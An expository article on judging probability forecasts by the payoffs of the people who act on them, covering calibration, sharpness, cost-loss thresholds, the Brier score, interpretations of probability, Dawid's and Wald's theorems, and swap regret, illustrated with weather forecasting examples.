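# Calibration and decisions: judging probabilistic predictions by the payoffs of the people who use them

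## What a probability forecast is and how it enters a decision

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower defaults. Meteorologists, doctors, lenders and computer programs all issue such forecasts, and other people act on them. One way to judge the forecasts is to compare them with what happened. Another is to measure how well the people who relied on them did. These two methods can give different results, and researchers in statistics, meteorology, economics and computer science have studied how they are related.

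Below, p is the forecast and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

### Calibration, base rate and sharpness

A probability forecast needs a well-defined event. The National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* defines the chance of rain in US forecasts as the probability of at least 0.01 inch of rain or melted snow at a given point within a stated period of one to twelve hours. A forecast of 20% therefore means a 1-in-5 chance of measurable rain where you are, not rain for a fifth of the day.

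If a forecast gives a 20% chance of rain and it rains, we can't tell whether the forecast was wrong, because events with a 20% chance sometimes happen. We couldn't have told from a dry day either. A single day can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%. Grading the forecaster would be easy if we could observe the true probability of rain, but as Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, we only ever observe outcomes.

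A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for every probability p they use, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases given that forecast. Checking this requires many forecasts. For example, we can take all the days on which the forecaster gave a 20% chance of rain and count how many were wet.

Real forecasters come close to this in places. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) checked almost 13 million rain forecasts from three American providers. The figures below, from a sheet of their data titled *TWC Central*, cover 289,030 forecasts that the Weather Channel made for seven central states between November 2008 and October 2010. The lower row is the observed frequency, p̂.

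| Forecast p | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain observed p̂ | 9% | 12% | 18% | 29% | 48% | 56% | 44% | 79% | 84% | 93% | 93% |

Forecasts from 10% to 30% match the observed frequencies well. The match at 60% is poor, probably because of forecasts made long in advance. Rain followed a 60% forecast only 38% of the time at eight days ahead, and only 34% at nine. It also rained about one time in eleven when the forecast was "no chance of rain". Someone who had this table could correct the forecasts by replacing each stated number with the one beneath it, so that 60% becomes 44%. The result is called the *recalibrated forecast*. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, an earlier study by Bickel and Kim, covered 42 locations over 14 months. It found that short-range forecasts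 between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% or above 90% were not.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast informative. Suppose that in some city it rains on 30 days out of 100, so the overall frequency, or *base rate*, of rain is 30%. An almanac that prints "30%" for every day of the year is perfectly calibrated, because 30% is its only forecast and it rains on exactly 30% of days. But it doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy. Gopalan and Hu use the same case to make this point.

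Now add two human forecasters, Ana and Ben, to the same 100 days.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Days with that forecast | Of which rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| Ana | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Ana | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Ben | 20% | 80 | 16 |
| Ben | 70% | 20 | 14 |

All three are perfectly calibrated. Ana and Ben differ from the almanac in *sharpness*, which is how far calibrated forecasts spread away from the base rate towards 0 and 1, and so how much information they give the user. The definition covers only calibrated forecasts because anyone can spread their forecasts out by choosing 0% and 100% at random. Ana might say 50% and Ben 20% about the same Tuesday without either losing their calibration, because each number is an average over a different group of days.

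### From a probability to an action

A number on a screen does nothing until somebody uses it. A *decision task* is a set of possible actions together with a payoff u for each pair of action and outcome. The standard example is an umbrella, with these payoffs:

| | Rain (y = 1) | Dry (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 0 | −1 |
| Leave it at home | −3 | 0 |

Carrying it around on a dry day is a nuisance. Getting soaked is three times as bad.

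The *best response* to a forecast is the action with the highest expected payoff if the forecast is taken as the true probability. For an action a, that expected payoff is

p · u(a, 1) + (1 − p) · u(a, 0).

Carrying the umbrella has an expected payoff of p · 0 + (1 − p) · (−1) = −(1 − p). Leaving it has an expected payoff of p · (−3) + (1 − p) · 0 = −3p. Carrying is better when −(1 − p) > −3p, which rearranges to 1 < 4p, or p > 1/4. At 25%, both have the same expected payoff, −3/4, so either choice is equally good.

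That crossover is the *action threshold*, q, the probability above which one of two actions becomes the better choice. Here q = 1/4. The threshold depends only on the relative size of the losses from the two possible mistakes. If acting needlessly brings a loss of 1 and failing to act brings a loss of 3, then q = 1/(1 + 3). Gopalan and Hu also use an umbrella example, but with losses of 0.1 for carrying it on a dry day and 0.9 for getting caught without it, so their walker should take it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%.

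The walker's decision depends only on which side of the threshold the forecast falls. With q = 1/4, forecasts of 30% and 95% lead to the same act, while 24% and 26% lead to opposite ones. This assumes the walker acts as if the forecast probability is correct, and whether a user should do that depends on calibration.

### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists usually write the problem in a slightly different form. A user faces some bad event, such as ice on a road. Protection costs C whether or not the ice comes. Without protection the user loses L if it comes and nothing if it does not. Going unprotected therefore has an expected cost of pL, against a certain cost of C, and the user should protect when pL > C, that is, when

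p > C/L.

The cost-loss ratio C/L is the same as the action threshold. The umbrella example fits this form if you subtract 1 from both payoffs in the rain column, which doesn't change which action is better. Then the cost C of carrying the umbrella is 1 in any weather and the loss L from getting soaked is 4, so C/L = 1/4 as before.

The idea dates back to at least 1890, when a writer named Nichols argued that a tornado warning can be justified at a probability too low for an ordinary forecast. Nichols wrote that the decision depends on "not simply the likelihood of the event but its relative importance". Murphy (1996) describes the paper in *The Finley Affair*, a history of early disputes over how to grade weather forecasts. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the cost-loss model itself to work by Ångström in 1922. The cost-loss model is still used today, and *GenCast*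 (2023) uses it to evaluate forecasts from Google DeepMind's AI weather model.

Thresholds in practice tend to be low, because people mostly use protection that is cheap compared with the damage. Richardson collects estimates of C/L from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins outdoors, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft carries, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Few such studies exist, so they give only a rough idea of the range.

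The main reason to publish a probability is that users differ this much. A plain "rain" or "no rain" forecast imposes one threshold on all of them. Richardson tested whether yes/no forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, made five days ahead for more than 1 mm of rain, saved users money compared with the better of always protecting and never protecting. Users with C/L near 0.3 got up to 40% of the saving that perfect forecasts would have brought. Those with C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6 saved nothing, and on the estimates above they include the orchards, the raisins and the road gritters. Probability forecasts from the same centre helped a much wider range of users, because each could act at their own threshold.

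The pattern also appears in AI forecasting. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares two AI weather systems and reports that, for unusual warmth one day ahead, yes/no forecasts had value only for ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, while probability forecasts had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.71.

Whether the errors in the Weather Channel's forecasts matter depends on the user's threshold. For the umbrella carrier, whose threshold is 25%, none of them do. Every forecast of 20% or less went with an observed frequency below 25%, and every forecast of 30% or more went with one above it, so correcting the forecasts would not change any of the carrier's decisions. But a raisin grower with a threshold of 3% would leave the fruit out on the "0%" days, which is a mistake because it rained on 9% of them.

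### Accuracy, the Brier score and two users who disagree

Most people's first idea for grading a forecaster is to count how often they were right. *Accuracy* is the share of correct yes/no calls:

accuracy = (number of correct calls) / n,

where n is the number of forecasts. To apply it to probabilities one first has to turn them into calls, usually by reading anything above 50% as "yes".

In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes, which became the best-known warning about accuracy. In 2,803 forecasts, he correctly predicted a tornado 28 times and no tornado 2,680 times, an accuracy of 96.6%. Within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%, since a tornado occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions.

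Finley's forecasts were better than no forecasts for some users but not for others. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and missed 23 tornadoes, so a user who protected whenever Finley predicted one would have paid 100C + 23L. Never protecting would have cost 51L, and always protecting would have cost 2,803C. Following Finley was therefore cheaper than either for anyone with C/L between about 0.009 and 0.28. Across most of the range where Richardson's estimates fall, Finley was more useful than a forecaster who never predicted a tornado, despite being less accurate.

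The usual score for probabilities is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% adds 0.09 to the sum if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Unlike accuracy, the score depends on how confident the forecaster was. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe.

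We can now compare Ana, Ben and the almanac for two users. The first is the umbrella carrier with q = 1/4. The second puts on an open-air concert every evening. Cancelling on a dry evening has a payoff of −3, playing in the rain has a payoff of −2, and the other two combinations have a payoff of 0, so the threshold for cancelling is 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. A threshold this high is plausible. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) gives the example of a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%.

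| Over the 100 days | Almanac | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 78% |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Umbrella carrier's total payoff | −70 | −40 | −54 |
| Concert promoter's total payoff | −60 | −60 | −50 |

The umbrella carrier should listen to Ana, because rain is unlikely enough on her 10% days to leave the umbrella at home. The promoter should listen to Ben. Ana never goes above 50%, so the promoter would never cancel on her advice and would do just as well with the almanac. Ben is more accurate than Ana, but they have the same Brier score and are equally well calibrated.

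The same thing happens with real forecasts. Loveday and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology compared the Bureau's automated thunderstorm forecasts with its official ones, which meteorologists edit by hand, over the tropical seas north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. One day ahead, the official forecasts were worse for users with thresholds between 22% and 29%, and as good or better for everyone else. This was because the meteorologists regularly lowered forecasts to just under 30%, which helped users with thresholds of 30% and above and hurt those with thresholds just below that.

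Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, found a similar reversal in forecasts of solar flares. A system from Trinity College Dublin served users better at thresholds up to about 0.30, and one from the Korean Space Weather Agency served them better above 0.50. In the same contest, though, the forecasts of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration beat the Korean ones at every threshold, so no user would have had a reason to prefer the Korean forecasts.

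If one forecaster is better for every user, the scoring method hardly matters. It matters for Ana and Ben because they do better with different forecasters. A single score will either match one user's ranking and contradict the other's, or show a tie that neither would agree with.

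## What a predicted probability means for someone who has to act

Suppose the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow. The umbrella carrier calculates an expected payoff of −0.4 for carrying the umbrella and −1.8 for leaving it at home, so carrying looks better. But the actual payoff will be 0, −1 or −3, so why should weighting the possible payoffs by 0.6 and 0.4 help anyone decide? Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, complains that most writers on decisions assume that it does. Part of the trouble is that people disagree about what the 0.6 refers to.

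### Frequencies, beliefs and chances

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of similar cases in which the event happens, so a 60% chance of rain means that it rains on 60 out of 100 days like tomorrow. This explains why payoffs are weighted by probability, since someone who faces many such days will receive the payoffs in roughly those proportions.

The difficulty is that "like tomorrow" can refer to different groups of days. Tomorrow is a day in October, a day after a wet day and a day with falling air pressure, and it rains with a different frequency in each group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the *problem of the reference class* in 1949. Doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a figure that presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Grouping patients differently could have produced another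 number. Narrowing the group doesn't solve the problem, because the narrowest group contains only Jolie, and the frequency there is 0 or 1. Stating the group explicitly isn't enough either. Höltgen points out that two mortality tables can give different values even for "the probability that a consumptive Englishman aged 50 lives to 61".

On the belief reading, a probability measures a person's confidence, which we can find out by asking which bets they regard as fair. The usual argument for making such beliefs obey the laws of probability is that people who break them can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Someone who is 60% confident of rain and also 60% confident of no rain would pay 0.60 for each of two tickets, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it stays dry. They would spend 1.20 and get back 1. Beliefs that obey the laws are *coherent*, but they can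 still lead to bad decisions. A man in a desert who is 90% confident of rain every morning, and 10% confident of a dry day, is coherent but will carry an umbrella all year needlessly.

On the physical-chance reading, a probability is a property of the set-up that produces the event, just as even odds seem to be a property of a coin. Karl Popper called such properties propensities. Many philosophers add that anyone who knows the chance of an event should adopt it as their degree of belief. But the chance is hard to find out, because nobody can observe a propensity, and to calculate one for a coin toss we would need the exact starting conditions. Even casino odds depend on what the gambler knows. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds, and used it successfully in casinos. If the world is deterministic, the physical chance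 of rain tomorrow is already 0 or 1, but a 60% forecast can still help people stay dry.

### Höltgen's account

Höltgen's way out is to stop asking what a single 0.6 refers to and look at what a batch of forecasts can do. Take a finite set of cases with forecasts p₁, …, p_d and outcomes y₁, …, y_d. The forecasts are calibrated *on that set* if

Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ,

so that adding up the forecasts gives the number of events. Forecasts of 10%, 20% and 70% for three days add up to 1, so they are calibrated on those days if exactly one is wet, whichever it is. The ordinary definition of calibration applies this test separately to each group of cases with the same forecast. Höltgen allows any group.

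Now bring in payoffs. Once the user has chosen an action for day i, let uᵢ(1) be the payoff if it rains and uᵢ(0) the payoff if it doesn't. The total the user will actually receive is

Σ [yᵢ uᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ) uᵢ(0)],

and the total the user would predict from the forecasts is the same expression with pᵢ in place of yᵢ. Höltgen proves that the two totals are equal if the forecasts are calibrated on every set of days that share the same uᵢ(1), and on every set that share the same uᵢ(0).

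The proof is a matter of counting. Pick one possible payoff, v. The user receives v on the rainy days with uᵢ(1) = v and on the dry days with uᵢ(0) = v. The number of times this happens is therefore

Σ yᵢ (over days with uᵢ(1) = v) + Σ (1 − yᵢ) (over days with uᵢ(0) = v).

Calibration on the days with uᵢ(1) = v lets us replace yᵢ by pᵢ in the first sum without changing its value, and calibration on the days with uᵢ(0) = v lets us do the same in the second. So the predicted number of times the user receives v equals the actual number. If we multiply this number by v and add up over all possible payoffs, we find that the predicted total payoff equals the actual total.

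Ana's forecasts for the umbrella carrier show this at work.

| Forecast and action | Days | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, leave the umbrella | 50 | 50 × 0.1 × (−3) = −15 | 5 wet days × (−3) = −15 |
| 50%, carry it | 50 | 50 × 0.5 × (−1) = −25 | 25 dry days × (−1) = −25 |
| All | 100 | −40 | −40 |

Ana could not have told the carrier which five of the 50 days forecast at 10% would be wet, but the carrier didn't need to know, because every soaking is equally bad.

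The match needn't be perfect. If seven of those 50 days had been wet instead of five, the carrier would have ended up 6 worse off than predicted. Höltgen also shows that grouping nearly equal payoffs is enough. If the payoffs in each group differ by at most δ, the prediction is off by at most δ per decision.

This gives a reason to maximise expected payoff. If the forecasts are calibrated on the sets that matter for each of two policies, the policy with the higher predicted total will earn more. Decision theorists usually justify maximising expected utility differently. Leonard Savage proved that people whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules act as if they were maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. But those probabilities might be the desert man's, and Savage's theorem doesn't guarantee that the choices will turn out well. Höltgen derives expected utility maximisation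 from two assumptions, that the forecasts are calibrated on the relevant sets and that the user cares about the total. A user who cares only about avoiding the worst payoff should instead carry the umbrella whenever the forecast is above zero.

### Which sets of days matter

The umbrella carrier's decision depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 25%. So for this user, the forecasts need to be calibrated only on two sets of days, those with forecasts below 25% and those with forecasts above it.

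A user's total payoff can match the prediction even when the forecasts are miscalibrated. Suppose a forecaster says 0% on 50 days and 20% on another 50, and it rains on five days in each group. The forecasts add up to 10 wet days, and there are 10. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home every day predicts a total payoff of −30 and gets −30. Yet both forecasts are wrong, since it rained on 10% of the days in each group. A user who takes precautions whenever the forecast is above 15% would take them on all the "20%" days, when it would have been better to take none.

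A public forecaster has to serve people with different thresholds, so for every threshold t, the forecasts must be calibrated both on the days when the forecast is below t and on the days when it is above t. Calibration at each forecast value is sufficient for this, as Höltgen notes, and it is also necessary. If the sums of forecasts and outcomes match for all forecasts below 15% and for all forecasts below 25%, then subtracting one from the other shows that they match for the forecasts in between, those of 20%. So requiring forecasts to work for every user with a fixed threshold gives the ordinary definition of calibration.

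Under that condition, carrying the umbrella whenever the forecast is above 25% earns at least as much in actual payoffs as any other threshold rule. With Ana's forecasts there are only three such rules. Never carrying it earns −90, always carrying it earns −70, and carrying it only on the "50%" days earns −40.

Threshold rules are only some of the possible policies. Over 100 days the carrier could choose any of 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of actions, about 10³⁰, and the best of them is to carry the umbrella on exactly the 30 wet days, for a total of 0. Another is to carry it only on day 12. Day 12 is then the only day on which rain would bring a payoff of 0, so it forms a set by itself, and calibration on that set means p₁₂ = y₁₂. The same argument applies to every other day, so to rank all the sequences by their predicted totals, the forecaster would have to say 0% or 100% every day and always be right.

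Real users are somewhere in between. A walker who minds getting wet more on working days needs forecasts calibrated separately for working days and weekends, and one whose umbrella fails in strong wind needs calibration on windy days too.

Höltgen has since reworked the account in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), keeping the proof and adding an answer to Perdomo and Recht. They argued in 2025 that the use of calibration "comes in terms of communication" and that it means little beyond giving people a shared way to read a forecast. They have a point about the almanac, which is calibrated but tells you nothing about any particular day. Part of Höltgen's answer is that a calibrated forecaster leads to better decisions than a miscalibrated one who tells the days apart equally well. Suppose a colleague of Ana's sorts the days as she does but says 20% where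 she says 50%. The umbrella carrier would then never carry the umbrella, and would earn −90 instead of −40.

### Probabilities as outputs of a method

Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a *prediction method*: someone chooses which features of the situation to consider, and a rule turns those features into a number. A weather service measures temperature and pressure and feeds them into a computer model. A gambler counts the faces of a die and ignores the name of the croupier. Jolie's doctors noted a mutation and looked up a frequency. On this view, a probability depends on the chosen features and the rule as well as on the event.

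Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because different methods are calibrated on different sets and users can pick one that is calibrated on the sets they care about. This works well for the umbrella carrier, who can follow Ana, and the concert promoter, who can follow Ben. Neither has to find out any day's "real" probability. It works less well for Jolie. If two calibrated methods had supported opposite decisions, asking which sets she cared about would not have helped, since she had one decision to make.

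Users need forecasts that will be calibrated, but they only have a record of past forecasts. Höltgen connects the two with a standard result about sampling. Suppose a method overstates the chance of rain by 20 percentage points on average over a large population of days. At most about 11% of the possible samples of 200 days from that population would show an average overstatement of less than 5 points. For samples of 500 days, the figure is 0.4%. So a good record over a long period is rarely a fluke, provided that the days on record and the days to come are like draws from the same population. Höltgen doesn't claim to have shown that they are, and a change in the climate or the instruments could make this assumption false.

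### One case and no frequency

Someone who thinks of probabilities as beliefs may object to all of this. If a patient is 60% confident that an operation will work, that belief is about one operation and has no frequency to match, so calibration can't be what makes 60% the right number.

One reply is that we can pool beliefs about unrelated events. Dawid stresses in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that checking calibration does not require repeated trials under constant conditions. People can state how sure they are of claims about the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR, and we can then check what fraction of the claims made with 80% confidence are true.

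Höltgen replies that we should judge policies, not single acts. Following a 60% forecast makes sense because following such forecasts is a good policy, and the number's authority comes from the record of the method that produced it. The two versions of the account differ on how much authority the record gives. In 2024 Höltgen wrote that a single prediction "does not have much meaning on its own", but in 2026 allowed that a good record gives some reason, perhaps a weak one, to rely on the method in the next case.

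Neither version guarantees that a few grave decisions will turn out as predicted, and both suggest that more caution may be sensible for such decisions. A surgeon who performs 500 operations can expect the totals to roughly match the predictions, but a patient has only one operation. C. S. Peirce noticed this gap in 1878 and argued that people who reason by probabilities must care about the fate of the whole community as well as their own. That is a difficult demand to make of someone deciding on surgery.

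### Must a rational forecaster be calibrated?

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and update them on evidence. They usually require only that a rational person's beliefs be coherent, not that they match how often events happen. Dawid proved that coherent forecasters nevertheless expect to be calibrated.

The forecaster in the theorem announces a probability of rain each evening, knowing everything that has happened so far, including how the earlier forecasts turned out. Someone then selects a test set of days by any rule, as long as they decide whether to include each day before its weather is known. (If they could wait, they could pick only the dry days and make any forecaster look bad.) For the selected days up to day k, let f_k be the average forecast and r_k the share that were wet. Dawid proved that, if the selection goes on for ever, a coherent forecaster must assign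 probability 1 to r_k − f_k shrinking to zero. Selecting the days with a forecast of about 30% gives ordinary calibration as a special case.

A forecaster who says 30% believes there is a 30% chance that the outcome will exceed the forecast by 0.7 and a 70% chance that it will fall short by 0.3, so the expected error is zero. Past errors can't change this, because the forecast already uses everything the forecaster knows. The forecaster therefore expects the errors to cancel out in the long run.

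Suppose that every evening a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. If she is coherent, she has to regard the results as tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeds her figure on 80 of the first 100 days, something to which she gave a probability of less than one in a billion has happened. She can name higher temperatures from then on, but she must still be exactly 50% confident that the next one is too low. She also can't correct her own probabilities. If it rains on only 20% of the days she calls 30%, a user can read her 30% as 20%, but sheTAlready knew that record when she said 30%, so changing the number would mean admitting that her stated belief was not what her evidence supported. Dawid concludes that recalibrating such forecasts is incoherent, and presents this as a serious problem for the theory of coherence, since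 no sensible forecaster is that sure of being calibrated.

A forecaster can also expect to be calibrated and turn out not to be. Oakes (1985) showed that no "self-calibrating" priors exist, meaning starting beliefs that would secure calibration however events turned out. Suppose the weather is dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50% and wet otherwise. Every forecast above 50% then fails. Forecasters can avoid this failure by choosing their numbers partly at random, even if they know nothing about the weather. Dawid also points out that if the forecaster's model includes the process that generates the weather, then under mild conditions the forecasts will end up calibrated.

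In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) reviewed the known theorems and found that a coherent person always expects to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast, but may not if they don't learn the outcomes.

Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, gives an example in which a rational person knows in advance that they will be miscalibrated. An urn holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. For each toss, you should be 60% confident that it will land heads. But all ten tosses will land the same way, so either all or none of the things you are 60% confident of will happen.

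Höltgen's condition also fails when we add payoffs. If you win 1 for each head and lose 1 for each tail, the predicted total over the ten tosses is 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2, but the actual total will be 10 or −10. The bet is still a good one, and over many fresh draws you would average about 2 per draw. But a farmer whose dry days all come in one drought is in much the same position as someone who gets only one draw from the urn.

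Many studies have found that people's confidence in their answers exceeds the share they get right, and psychologists have inferred that people are irrationally overconfident. Dorst mainly challenges this inference, arguing that it requires two conditions. The person judging the test must be willing to defer to whatever confidence the test-taker's evidence supports, and must think that, given that level of confidence, learning that one answer is right gives no evidence about the others. In the urn example, the answers aren't independent in this way. The deference condition fails for a pupil whose teacher gave her an outdated geography book, because we know the book is outdated and she doesn't.

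Difficult tests break it too. Dorst asked 200 Americans which of two large US cities had more people and how sure they were. Sorting the questions by how many people got them right gave these results:

| Questions | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |
| Easy (more than 75% correct) | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| Hard (less than 75% correct) | 75.1% | 45.2% |

Psychologists have taken overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones as a sign of irrationality. Dorst simulated an ideal subject who always has exactly the right confidence, and found a milder version of the same pattern. On the simulated tests where only 60% of the answers were right, the subject's average confidence was 72.7%. Some of those tests had harder questions, which the subject allowed for, but on others the subject had bad luck that nobody could have foreseen. The real subjects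 did worse than the ideal one, so Dorst doesn't clear them of irrationality, but they were closer to the ideal than a direct comparison of confidence with accuracy would suggest.

For someone who acts on forecasts, it hardly matters whether a miscalibrated forecaster is to blame. The pupil with the outdated book did nothing wrong, but her answers are still unreliable. Dorst agrees that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong past judgments were and how to do better. But Dorst identified the hard questions by looking at the answers. A user who has to decide beforehand can't pick out those questions, and so can't benefit from knowing that confidence was too high on them. Dawid similarly bars his tester from choosing days by their weather.

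### Intervals and Wald's theorem

Cyan, a writer on the forum LessWrong, gives a different argument that rational people can't always be calibrated. It concerns forecasts of quantities, such as "I am 90% sure that the river is between these two levels". Statisticians can construct such ranges, called confidence intervals, so that they contain the true value in 90% of repeated measurements, *whatever the true value is*. Bayesian intervals generally lack this property.

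Suppose a Bayesian thinks the river's level, measured from its usual height, follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She takes one reading, with an error that also has standard deviation 1. Her 90% interval is then half the reading plus or minus 1.16. Intervals made this way contain the true level 98% of the time if it is 0, but only 63% of the time if it is 2. Averaged over all levels in the proportions she expects, they contain it exactly 90% of the time.

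In *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive? (Part two)*, Cyan uses a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald to argue against simply relying on confidence intervals. The theorem concerns rules that turn data into actions. Each rule has an average loss for each possible true state of the world. One rule *dominates* another if its average loss is never higher and is lower in at least one state. A rule that no other rule dominates is *admissible*. Wald's *complete class theorem* is that, under weak conditions, the admissible rules are the ones that minimise expected loss for some Bayesian starting belief. Cyan concludes that a rational decision-maker has to act like a Bayesian and therefore can't be perfectly calibrated in every situation. In *Complete Class*, Abram Demski calls the theorem the best justification for Bayesian decision theory.

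But admissibility is easy to achieve. Someone who ignores the reading and always guesses that the river is at its usual height has an admissible rule, because no other rule can do as well when the guess is right. The rule is still a poor way to predict floods. Wald's theorem doesn't help the user choose a starting belief, and a bad one can lead to large losses.

The conflict is also narrower than Cyan's title suggests. The Bayesian gives up the right coverage at each possible true level taken separately. But a user looking at one of her intervals doesn't know the true level, so can't pick out the cases where it is 2. The user's losses depend on how often the intervals contain the true level over all the days the user relies on them. That will be 90% of the time if river levels occur as often as her starting belief supposes, and less if high water is more common than she thinks.

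## Why a user of calibrated forecasts should act on them as stated

If forecasts are calibrated, no way of turning them into actions gives a user a higher average payoff than acting on them as stated, whatever the user's payoffs are. This includes the ways people often second-guess forecasts, such as knocking ten points off every one because they think the weather service exaggerates, or taking an umbrella at a 10% chance of rain because they got soaked last week.

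### The theorem and its proof

A *rule* assigns one action to each forecast, such as "leave the umbrella at 10% and carry it at 50%". A user who follows a rule r for n days earns an average of

(1/n) Σ u(r(pᵢ), yᵢ).

As Gopalan and Hu state the theorem, forecasts are calibrated if and only if the best response earns at least as much as any other rule in every decision task.

To prove the first part, sort the days by forecast. Take all the days with forecast p, and let p̂ be the frequency of rain on them. A rule can't tell these days apart, so it assigns them all the same action a. The average payoff on them is

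p̂ · u(a, 1) + (1 − p̂) · u(a, 0).

This is also the expected payoff of action a when the probability of rain is p̂, so the action that maximizes it is the best response to p̂. If the forecasts are calibrated, p̂ = p, so that action is the best response to the forecast as stated. The action chosen for one group of days does not affect the other groups, so a rule that is best on each group is best overall.

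Besides the three threshold rules compared earlier, the one other rule the umbrella carrier could follow with Ana's forecasts is to carry the umbrella only on the 10% days.

| On Ana's 10% days | On her 50% days | Total payoff over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | Carry | −15 − 25 = −40 |
| Carry | Carry | −45 − 25 = −70 |
| Leave | Leave | −15 − 75 = −90 |
| Carry | Leave | −45 − 75 = −120 |

The first rule is the best response. The proof also works for a user with fifty actions, and Ana doesn't need to know any of her users' payoffs.

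For the converse, a single decision task is enough. Suppose the action is to name a number a between 0 and 1, and the payoff is 1 − (a − y)². Naming 0.7 pays 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it stays dry. On days when it rains with frequency p̂, naming a earns an average of

1 − p̂(1 − a)² − (1 − p̂)a² = 1 − p̂(1 − p̂) − (a − p̂)²,

which is largest when a = p̂. Putting p in place of p̂ shows that the best response to a forecast of p is to name p itself. A user who does so loses (p − p̂)² per day compared with naming p̂. If no rule beats the best response, this loss must be zero for every forecast, so p = p̂ throughout and the forecasts are calibrated.

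The umbrella task could not have proved this, because a miscalibrated forecast does no harm to the person deciding whether to carry an umbrella if it stays on the right side of their 25% threshold. But every such error harms users whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the actual frequency. When the Weather Channel forecast a 60% chance of rain, it rained 44% of the time, so a user with a threshold of 50% took precautions that they should have skipped.

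*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes calibration as giving users two guarantees, "no surprises" and "no regrets". No surprises means that users earn on average what the forecasts led them to expect, which is close to what Höltgen proved. No regrets means that no other rule for acting on the forecasts would have earned them more.

### Swap regret

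Researchers often state the theorem in terms of regret. After the 100 days, a user might think "every time I left the umbrella at home, I should have carried it". *Swap regret* is how much more the user would have earned by following the best fixed rule for replacing each action with another. *External regret* is how much more they would have earned by taking the best single action every day.

Suppose a printing error swaps Ana's two forecasts, so that the umbrella carrier reads 50% on the days when it rains 10% of the time, and 10% on the days when it rains 50% of the time. The carrier now earns −120. Carrying the umbrella every day would have earned −70, so the external regret is 50. Swapping the two actions would have earned −40, so the swap regret is 80.

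In the 1990s Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that forecasts are calibrated if and only if users who best-respond to them have no swap regret in every decision task. The theorem implies that calibrated forecasts leave these users with no swap regret, because replacing one action with another is a way of changing the rule. The converse follows from the number-naming task, where each forecast leads to a different action, so a user who can replace actions can correct each forecast separately.

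With fewer actions, swap regret can miss part of the loss. Ana's colleague says 20% where Ana says 50%, which leaves the umbrella carrier with −90. The only possible swap is to carry the umbrella every day, which earns −70, so the swap regret is 20. But choosing a separate action for each of the colleague's two forecasts would have earned −40, so the carrier lost 50 by trusting them. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) counts the loss in this second way and measures miscalibration by the largest such loss that any user could suffer.

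Regret is also misleading when forecasts hardly ever repeat. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, imagine a forecaster whose forecasts can be any number between 1/3 and 2/3 and always equal the true chance. In a record of any length, each forecast appears only once, so a user looking back can find a rule that pairs each forecast with the outcome that followed it. In the number-naming task, that rule would have earned 1 every day, about 0.24 more than the best response, even though the forecasts were perfect. The paper's solution is for users to round forecasts before acting on them, so that each rounded value covers many days.

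### The best payoff as a curve

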